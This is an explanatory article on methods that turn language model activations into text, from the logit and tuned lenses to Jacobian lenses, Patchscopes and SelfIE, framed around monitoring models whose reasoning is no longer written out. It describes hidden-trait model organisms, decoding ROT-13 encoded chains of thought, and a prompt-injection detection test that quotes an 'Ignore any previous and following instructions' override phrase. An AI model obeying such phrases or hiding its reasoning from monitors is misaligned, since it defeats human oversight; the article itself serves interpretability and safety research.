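# Reading Language Model Activations as Text: Tuned Lens, LatentQA, Activation Oracles and Natural Language Autoencoders

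## What is an activation, and what does reading one mean?

A large language model takes in text, does arithmetic on lists of numbers, and puts out text. An activation is one of those lists, the vector that the model computes at one layer and one position in the text. Nobody can make sense of such a vector by looking at it, so since 2020 researchers have built methods that turn it into words. The earliest, the logit lens, lists the words that the model's output stage would rate most likely if it were applied to the vector directly, skipping the remaining layers. In newer methods, a second language model answers questions about the vector or describes it in a few paragraphs of English. A reader is any method of this kind, and the target model is the model whose activations it reads.

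An easier way to find out what a model is working on is to read what it writes. Models that solve hard problems usually write out intermediate steps, their chain of thought, and a person or another model can check those steps for signs of trouble. But models now do more of the work without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make such checks possible are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, with no written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that take about 6 minutes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes the same trend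 in Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as a reason to inspect activations directly. The trend will probably continue. At OpenAI, Pachocki and fourteen co-authors found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that the better a base model predicts text, the better it reasons without writing. This doesn't mean that models are hiding anything, but a chain of thought with no signs of trouble is now weaker evidence that there is none.

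### From prompt to prediction

A language model first splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. It then looks up a vector of $d$ numbers, called an embedding, for each token. From there, each position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, which each layer updates by adding another vector to it.

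A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, always from earlier ones to later ones, so the vector at "is" can pick up something about France. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately, and a good deal of factual recall seems to happen there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out the rescaling steps inside the layer:

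$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is what the layer receives and $h_\ell$ is what it passes on. Applying the rule again and again from the embedding $h_0$ gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

The activation at layer 20 is the token's embedding plus everything that twenty attention blocks and twenty MLPs have added to it. Because of these additions, one vector can carry many kinds of information at once, such as the current word, its grammar, the topic, something about the user, and a prediction of what comes next. Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, so the five-token prompt produces 160 activations, or about 655,000 numbers. A method for reading activations usually receives one or a few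 of these vectors.

After the last layer $L$, the model takes the vector at the final position and brings it to a standard scale. This is the final normalisation; in most current models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, a logit, for its token. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

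$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_L), \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and "Paris" scored 5, "Lyon" 3 and "the" 1. The softmax would give them about 87%, 12% and 2%. The model picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the prompt and starts again with six tokens.

Only one of the 160 activations went through the unembedding matrix to produce that word. The other 159 affect the output only through later layers, and training doesn't force them into a form that the unembedding matrix can decode into words.

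### What a reader can claim

One example shows both the appeal of reading activations and the problem with it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and read the activation at the line break that follows. The next word was "His", but the description their method produced repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, and the model later ended the second line with "rabbit". The activation seems to have held a plan for a rhyme several words ahead. However, the description also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

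Saying that the reader found "rabbit" in the activation means, at minimum, that some method can extract that information from it. The model may not use the information, since, as Barez and colleagues point out, an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To show that the model does use it, researchers have to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

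Readers that are themselves language models raise a further doubt, because they can work out rhymes on their own. If such a reader can tell from the activation that the text mentions a carrot and ends in "grab it", it can guess "rabbit" whether or not the target model had already chosen that word. A correct guess would therefore not be evidence that the target model had planned the rhyme.

Words may also not be the right medium for describing activations. Barez and colleagues write that a network may consistently use concepts that people have no name for, and that some internal computations may have no faithful description in natural language. A reader built to output English will still produce an English description in those cases.

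### Neighbouring tools and terms

Much of the evidence about readers comes from comparing them with simpler tools or from tests built with those tools.

The usual baseline is the linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's entries that researchers fit to labelled examples so that it predicts one property:

$$\hat{y} = g(W_{\text{probe}}\,h_\ell + b_{\text{probe}})$$

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a statement is true, $W_{\text{probe}}$ is a single row of weights, $b_{\text{probe}}$ is a constant, and $g$ converts the total into a probability. A probe takes very little compute to run, but it gives only one number, about the property it was fitted to. High accuracy is evidence that the property can be decoded from the activation, but a flexible enough probe can also score well by memorising. To check for this, Barez and colleagues describe fitting the same probe to random labels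 and subtracting its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that needs no labels. It rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary of thousands or more. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, but a person or a model still has to name it by looking at the texts that activate it most. Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes this and argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons make sense as they are. The usefulness of readers does not depend on whether this is true, because a reader takes in the whole vector.

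A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to an activation to push the model towards a concept or behaviour. They often get it by averaging activations over texts that show the concept, doing the same for texts that do not, and subtracting. In the form that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use, with $\Delta$ for the direction and $\alpha$ for the strength, the change is

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

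They tried this on the couplet, steering from rabbit towards mouse at the line break. About half the time, the model rhymed on "mouse" or "house" instead. This is decent evidence that something in the activation at that point affects the rhyme, which the description alone could not have established.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher can run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and, at some layer, overwrite the vector at "Italy" with the vector that "France" had in the earlier prompt. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, the new vector encoded the country in a form that later layers use.

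Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a model by training far fewer numbers. It freezes the original weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Researchers use LoRA to train ordinary language models to read activations, and also to train secrets into the models that they then try to read.

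A model with such a secret is called a model organism. Its makers trained it to have a hidden trait that they know, so they can score a tool against the right answer. In an auditing game, an investigator who does not know the trait tries to find it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game built around a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that puts chocolate in every recipe, asks for tips and breaks coding conventions. One hidden motivation drives dozens of such quirks, and the auditor must name that motivation to win, rather than just list the quirks.

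### Kinds of reader

Readers produce different kinds of output. The lenses produce a ranked list of tokens, which is quick to scan but limited to the pieces in the model's vocabulary. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If the list shows only "photo", a person can't tell whether it refers to that word or to one of many others. Activation oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to take activations as input, answer questions in plain English. This suits an investigator who already has a suspicion. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) write a description without being asked a question, which helps when nobody knows what to ask. However, they generate hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers that too much compute to spend on every token of a long transcript.

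Whether and how a reader was trained matters at least as much, because it determines which errors the reader is likely to make. Some readers require no training. The logit lens reuses the target model's own unembedding matrix. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, inserts an activation into a prompt and has an ordinary language model continue the text. That model was never trained on this kind of input, so the result can be distorted.

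Other readers learn from labelled examples, which pair an activation with a question and its correct answer. Researchers can write these answers only when they already know what the activation should contain, typically because they wrote the instructions that the target model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as the core limitation. People most want to use these readers when nobody knows the answer, so the readers have to generalise from easy cases to hard ones.

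An NLA learns without labels by reconstructing activations. One network describes an activation in text, another rebuilds the activation from that text alone, and training rewards a close match to the original. Because this objective measures only the match, it doesn't require the text to be true or even readable.

| Reader | What it outputs | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Ranked tokens | Nothing |
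| Jacobian lens | Ranked tokens | No labels; computed by averaging over many texts |
| Tuned lens | Ranked tokens | The target model's own final predictions |
| Patchscopes | Text that continues a chosen prompt | Nothing |
| LatentQA readers, activation oracles | Answers to questions | Mostly questions with known answers |
| Natural language autoencoders | Free descriptions | Reconstruction of the activation |

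Two of the lenses fit this scheme only loosely. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, estimates how a small change to an activation would change the model's final-layer vectors, on average over many prompts and positions, and uses this estimate to find the tokens that the activation tends to promote. It is calculated rather than trained, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version called J++ that learns some weights, mostly to remove parts of the average that give poor readings. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final prediction. It needs no human labels and does not try to reconstruct the activation.

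## How do the logit lens and tuned lens work?

A lens takes an activation from partway through a model, replaces the remaining layers with one simple operation, and applies the model's own output stage to get a ranked list of tokens. Lenses differ mainly in that operation. The logit lens skips it and applies the output stage directly to the activation, which works surprisingly well on some models and badly on others. Most later lenses are attempts to fix the logit lens's failures.

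### The logit lens

Write $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. The vector that reaches the output stage is the activation at layer $\ell$ plus whatever the remaining layers add:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} F_k(h_{k-1})$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero and treats $h_\ell$ as if it were the final vector:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

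This example uses a toy model whose activations have two entries and whose vocabulary has three tokens, and it ignores the normalisation. The rows of $W_U$ are $(1, 0)$ for "cat", $(0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(-1, 1)$ for "the". For the activation $h = (2, 1)$, the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and $-2 + 1 = -1$ for "the". The softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, so the lens's top token is "cat". The model might output something else, depending on what the skipped layers do.

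The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applying it to the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600-entry vectors. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved. The ranking was often close to the final one long before the last layer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess at the next token was "oreceptor", which later layers corrected to "oregressive". Another prompt ended its first sentence with a definition of plasma and then began to repeat the same wording. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" as the next word, but the word ranked low until the last few layers, so the model seems to retrieve it late.

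If a model rotated its vectors at every layer and undid the rotations at the end, its outputs would be the same, but the logit lens would return garbage. nostalgebraist offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so it is easiest for a layer to leave the existing coordinates alone. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and other models may not share them.

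### Where the logit lens fails

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens fails on several open models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, it gave no interpretable guesses before layer 21, even in a modified form that keeps the model's last layer. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often just the input token. So the lens's top tokens are mostly guesses about the next word in GPT-2, but in BLOOM they may only repeat the current one.

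The logit lens can also mislead when its output looks sensible, because at almost every layer it favours certain tokens whatever the text. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the final layer does over a large sample of text. Belrose and colleagues measured the bias with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ. It was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ 75-fold in size, were only 0.0068 bits apart. So a token may climb the ranking between layers 10 and 20 because a bias is fading, rather than because the model has computed something new.

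One cause is that the logit lens sets the skipped layers' contribution to zero. If those layers add a vector that is far from zero on average, the output stage receives an input unlike those it received in training. The other cause is drift, where different layers may represent the same information in different directions. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two entries with such high variance that they dominate the rest. When Belrose and colleagues removed those two, the statistics of the activations still changed steadily with depth, and distant layers resembled each other less than neighbouring ones did. Both problems are worst in early layers because they are furthest from the output stage.

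How far the coordinates drift is less clear now than it was in 2023. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved the outputs of single neurons to other layers of the same model and found that each output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is compatible with the earlier measurements of whole activations, which could change because later layers add new material without re-encoding the old. If that is mostly what happens, wrong coordinates are a smaller part of the problem than Belrose and colleagues thought.

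### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues kept the model's unembedding matrix and put a small trained correction in front of it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ is called the translator for layer $\ell$. The constant vector $b_\ell$ stands in for what the skipped layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those that the output stage uses. Each layer has its own translator, and the model's weights stay frozen.

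Training pushes the lens's distribution $q_\ell$ towards the model's own final distribution $p_L$ for the same position:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

In the toy example, suppose the later layers in effect swap the two entries of the activation. A translator that does the same turns $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 2)$. The logits become 1 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 1 for "the", so "dog" becomes the top token with a probability of about 0.58, and the others get 0.21 each. If the model's final output was 0.6 for "dog" and 0.2 for each of the others, the swap cuts the divergence from 0.86 bits to about 0.002. Training arrives at such a matrix through small adjustments over many tokens of text.

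Each translator starts as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and is trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs. For the largest GPT-2, a translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while the more obvious approach of learning a new unembedding matrix for each layer would require about 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues also found that this approach trained more slowly and often ended up with worse results.

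The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the actual next token better in all the model families tested. Translators trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model that other researchers had fine-tuned from it, almost as well as translators trained on Vicuna directly. On ordinary web text, the LLaMA translators' divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher, and on a dataset of assistant conversations there was no significant difference. This makes it easier to compare a model before and after fine-tuning with the same lens.

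### What the 2023 experiments found

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters, all far weaker than the models of 2026, so their numbers may not carry over to current models.

A trained translator brings a new worry, which is that it might pick up something in the activation that correlates with the final output but that the model never uses. To check for this, they devised causal basis extraction. The procedure looks for the direction $v$ whose removal changes the lens's output the most. Removing a direction here means replacing the activation's component along $v$ with its average over the dataset, and $r(h, v)$ stands for the result. The influence of $v$ on a function $f$, such as the lens, is

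$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

The procedure finds the most influential direction, then the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on. The researchers then removed each direction from the model's own activations and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. They found no direction that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

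They also checked whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to changes in the activations. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another randomly chosen text, then compared how the lens's output and the model's output changed. The changes agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This is good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information the model uses, but the lens may not find all of it. In the Pythia 410M experiment, removing even the directions with the least influence on the lens had some effect on the model's output.

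Applying the lens at every layer gives a sequence of next-token distributions, called a prediction trajectory. The layer after which the top prediction stops changing is a rough measure of how hard the example is for the model. Using 143 saved checkpoints of Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues compared this depth with how late in training the model's answer settled. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66, and it was higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. On one task, spotting duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens. Trajectories also showed that when a prompt contained wrongly labelled examples, accuracy in three smaller models peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last one.

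They then tried to use trajectories to detect prompt injection, in which someone inserts their own instructions into a model's input. They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without a message that began "Ignore any previous and following instructions" and demanded a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability of every answer option at every layer and gave these probabilities to standard outlier detectors fitted only to normal prompts. The table shows one detector's results, those of the local outlier factor, on five of the tasks. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The distance baseline measures how far a middle-layer activation is from those of normal prompts, without using the lens.

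| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance baseline | Model's score, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1) |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks, but the baseline matched it on those five and beat it on two others. The tuned lens was clearly ahead only on ARC-Challenge. The experiment shows that activations carried signs of the attack, but it is weak evidence that turning activations into tokens helped detect them. The attack also used the same wording every time, apart from the wrong answer.

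### What training towards the final output leaves out

The tuned lens estimates what the model would output next if it stopped at the current layer. It is a poor tool for finding content that the model holds but won't output next, because it isn't trained to show such content.

Suppose the toy activation had a third entry, making it $(2, 1, 3)$, and this entry affected only a word several positions later. Any weight the translator gave it would move the lens's distribution away from the next-token distribution and increase the loss. The best translator therefore gives it no weight, and the reading is "dog" whether the third entry is 3 or 300. The rhyme that Claude seems to have planned at the line break of the carrot couplet is a similar case. The next word was "His", so training a tuned lens on that position would reward probability on "His" and penalise probability on "rabbit".

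The same applies to an intermediate step in a calculation, or to a sign that the model has recognised a test, if the model never writes it out. A tuned lens may still show some of this content when it is related to plausible next words. But the better a lens predicts the output, the less it can add to what a person would learn by waiting for that output, which makes predictive accuracy an awkward objective for safety work.

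### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a lens at Anthropic for content that a model might put into words at some point, now or later. They start from the effect of a small change. If someone nudges the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final-layer vector changes slightly at that position and at every later position $t'$. A Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in entry $i$ of the final vector per unit change in entry $j$ of the activation. The lens averages this matrix over source positions, over all positions from the source onwards, and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text:

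$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If the later layers did nothing, the Jacobian at the same position would be the identity matrix, and the ranking would match the logit lens's. If they swapped the two entries of the original toy activation, the Jacobian would be the matrix that swaps them, and the reading would be "dog", as with the tuned lens. The tuned lens gives no weight to the third entry, but the Jacobian lens does, because the average includes the later position where that entry has an effect.

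A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word and how that particular prompt uses the direction. Averaging over prompts keeps mostly the general tendency. A Jacobian also differs from the tuned lens because it measures effects on the output. A direction that correlates with the output, but that no later layer responds to, contributes nothing to the Jacobian.

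When prompted to "Count to five and introspect deeply", Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. At intermediate layers, the lens listed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. In the last few layers, the list switched to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues also report lists with words describing a bug in code the model was reading and, when the model was given a protein's raw sequence, the protein's function. They also used the lens as an auditing tool.

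Lists like these are easy to over-interpret, so the interventions are more important. When the researchers suppressed the components of the activation that the lens picks out, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning that it did not write down. This suggests that the model uses at least some of what the lens shows. The researchers also draw the broader conclusion that these components work like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain, but the lens doesn't depend on that comparison. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* accepts that the method is finding something significant, whether or not the analogy holds, and warns that it is easy to read too much into after-the-fact analysis of such results.

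The lens is only a linear approximation, and in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Its token lists are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Early layers may look noisy because they don't yet contain anything a list of words could capture, or because the lens fails to pick up what they do contain. Software computes a Jacobian by working backwards from the last layer to the layer of interest, and errors can build up along this path, which is longest for early layers.

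The R-lens uses layerwise relevance propagation to change only this backward calculation, so the model's outputs stay the same. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. Inside the MLPs, it treats each nonlinear function as multiplication by a fixed number, and where two branches are multiplied together, it splits the credit evenly between them.

The R-lens was tested on prompts that depend on an unstated word, such as "Mars" in "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". Other prompts contained a misspelled word, described fame without naming it, asked for an opposite in Spanish, or gave the first line of a couplet. Each lens was scored by how often the word appeared among its top ten tokens. The R-lens scored higher than the Jacobian lens on all but the smallest models, and the gap grew with model size. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", "basketball"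 appeared at "Jordan" by layer 4 with the R-lens and by layer 20 with the Jacobian lens.

A word that appears in an early layer might be an association that the model never uses. To test this, the developers took 30 two-step questions and removed the direction for the unstated word from the activations. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens's direction lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's or the logit lens's. At least part of the early noise therefore came from the lens, and early layers hold some content that affects the answer.

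The J++ lens deals with a different source of noise. The Jacobian lens gives every source position equal weight, and, as Ayonrinde and Lindsey explain, some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities that corrupt the average. They group the activations at each layer into clusters, compute one Jacobian $J_{\ell,c}$ for each cluster $c$, and combine these with learned weights:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_{\ell,c}\, J_{\ell,c}$$

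The result is again one matrix per layer, so it can replace $J_\ell$ without other changes. The J++ lens also adopts the R-lens's backward calculation and filters spurious tokens out of the final list. In their evaluations, it revealed the unstated intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the other two lenses. They present this as an early, informal result. Comparing lists by eye requires some care, because the filtering can make a list look cleaner without improving the underlying matrix.

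So far, the main comparisons between these lenses come from the people who built them. That may change with WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for lenses of this kind, which mischief (2026) points to in *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to the growing number of variants.

### Reading encoded reasoning

Lenses are quick and don't require a written question, so researchers often use them as baselines for newer methods of reading activations, for example in tests on models trained to keep a secret. They may also help when a model's chain of thought is no longer in readable language. Fang and Marks (2025) tested this in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf". The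 final answers stayed in English.

They gave the model 50 questions about US state capitals. For example, to name the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California. In its encoded reasoning, it named the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time, so there was reasoning to recover.

Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens while the model was writing the cipher. In the middle-to-late layers, the top token was often the English word the model was about to finish spelling in code. The probability of the correct English word peaked around layer 58 and was low at layer 40. To recover whole transcripts, they took the top token at each position of layer 58, dropped repeats, and had a small language model turn the word list into a readable paragraph. A larger model graded the paragraph against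 the true English text. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 added little, but keeping only the tokens with high logits helped significantly.

The small model could have invented a plausible paragraph, particularly because all 50 questions have the same form. Fang and Marks checked for this by also having the grader compare transcripts from two randomly chosen questions, which gives the score that the shared form alone would earn. As they say, the method needs no knowledge of the cipher, but they used the true text to find that layer 58 worked best. Someone without that text would have to try several layers and look for the one that gives sensible English, which seems feasible.

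A bigger concern is that this model was probably easy to decode. Fine-tuning changed it only slightly, through low-rank updates, and did not change the unembedding matrix. The model was also trained on translations of the original model's English reasoning. As Fang and Marks point out, this may have led it to keep reasoning in English internally and encode the words at the end. A model that developed its own notation during reinforcement learning might have internal representations much further from English, and a logit lens would then recover less.

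## Can an untrained model describe an activation?

A lens can return only tokens, because it sends the activation straight to the model's output stage. Two methods from early 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE, instead insert the activation into a language model partway through a new prompt that asks for a description. The model then continues the prompt in ordinary text. The model isn't trained for this, so the methods work only if it can interpret a vector placed where a different one would normally be.

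### How Patchscopes works

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a model has made of the name "Diana, Princess of Wales" by layer 6. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, here just the name, and save the layer-6 activation at "Wales".
2. Optionally transform the activation with a function $f$. In most of their experiments, $f$ leaves it unchanged.
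3. Run a model on a separate target prompt, up to a chosen insertion layer $k$. Here the target prompt lists three examples in a fixed format, such as "Syria: Country in the Middle East", and ends with a placeholder, "x".
4. Overwrite the vector at "x" with the saved activation, run the remaining layers, and let the model continue the text.

With a bar for vectors in the second run, the overwriting step is

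$$\bar{h}_{k,\mathrm{x}} \leftarrow f(h_\ell)$$

Later positions read this vector through attention, so the model continues as if "x" were the name of something. With activations from layers 1 and 2, Vicuna 13B described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 5 it described the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and with layer 6 it named Diana. The model seems to assemble the name over its first few layers, starting from the last word and adding earlier ones.

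The logit lens is the special case in which $k$ is the last layer and $f$ changes nothing. No layers remain after the insertion, so the model applies its output stage directly to the activation:

$$\bar{h}_L \leftarrow h_\ell \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

The wording of the target prompt then makes no difference. Setting $f(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell$ gives the tuned lens. Inserting the activation at an earlier layer lets the model use its remaining layers to interpret it, but those layers can also add information that was not in the activation.

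### What Patchscopes recovered

The 2024 experiments used models of 6 to 13 billion parameters. In the first, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried to predict a model's next token from an intermediate activation. Their target prompt was a list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself, which encourages the model to repeat whatever the activation represents. From layer 10 onwards, this method matched the model's final top token more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens did, with gains of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. But their tuned lens was a regression onto final-layer activations, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained the original on output distributions, so it may have been a weaker baseline.

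They then tested whether GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, could name a property of something from its activation alone. To get a country's largest city, they inserted the country's activation at "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". They compared the results with linear probes on 12 tasks, six of which are shown below. The figures are accuracies averaged over source layers.

| Property | Linear probe | Patchscopes |
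|---|---|---|
| Food from a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| A company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| A country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas | 73.8% | 91.9% |
| A star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| The category an object belongs to | 65.6% | 54.8% |

Patchscopes was significantly better than the probe on six tasks and significantly worse on one. However, the scoring favored Patchscopes, because it was marked correct if the answer appeared anywhere in 20 generated tokens for at least one insertion layer, while the probe's single prediction had to be correct. Half of the tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for fitting a probe.

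The larger problem is that a correct answer may not show that the original model had already retrieved the CEO's name. If the activation identifies only the company, the model can recall the CEO in the layers after the insertion. Ghandeharioun and colleagues accept this, and make only the weaker claim that the activation contains enough information for the model to work out the answer.

They also used the method to repair reasoning. Vicuna 13B often failed on questions such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script", even when it could answer both halves separately. Moving the activation for the inner description into the outer question raised accuracy from 19.6% to 50%, compared with 35.7% when the model wrote out its reasoning. The test had only 46 questions, and a question counted as correct if any combination of layers succeeded, so 50% is closer to an upper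 bound than to the accuracy a user would get.

### SelfIE

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same procedure in *SelfIE*. They gave a chat model, Llama 2 70B, a user message made of five placeholders and began its reply with "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". At layer 3, they replaced the activation at each placeholder with the one they wanted to interpret, unchanged, and the model completed the reply.

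A model that has written "Mount Everest" may go on to write "is a popular tourist attraction" only because those words often follow. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues give each generated token $t_i$ a relevancy score, the difference that the activation makes to its probability:

$$\mathrm{rel}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h_\ell) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i})$$

Here $I$ is the prompt and $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far. If "Everest" had a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, its score would be 0.59. If "attraction" had a probability of 0.70 either way, its score would be zero, and a reader could ignore that word. A high score shows that the activation influenced the choice of word, but the resulting statement may still be false.

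The main test used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. Each of 3,400 passages described a series of actions. The model received the activation at an object's last mention and had to identify which of two states the object was in. Accuracy was between 60% and 80%, depending on the source layer, about the same as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing would give about 50%, so the lower end of that range is weak.

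Chen and colleagues also present readings of single prompts. In one, a string of exclamation marks in a jailbreak prompt seemed to give the model a sense of urgency. Such explanations are easy to find after the fact, so a controlled edit of the model is better evidence. They told the model to value humans above aliens, then adjusted layer 6 so that it produced an activation that SelfIE had described in terms of equality. The model favoured humans in all 100 unseen scenarios before the edit, and weighed both equally in 96 of them afterwards. The same edit with randomly chosen activations had this result in only 1% of cases, so the activation had roughly the effect that its description implied.

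### Why this works

The model has to interpret the inserted vector at a different layer from the one that produced it. Chen and colleagues suggest that it can because every layer adds to the same residual stream, and the output stage reads the total. This favours roughly the same directions across layers, which fits Shone and Dunlap's findings from moving neuron outputs between layers. The model can also already repeat or summarise earlier parts of a prompt, and the inserted vector takes the place of such a part.

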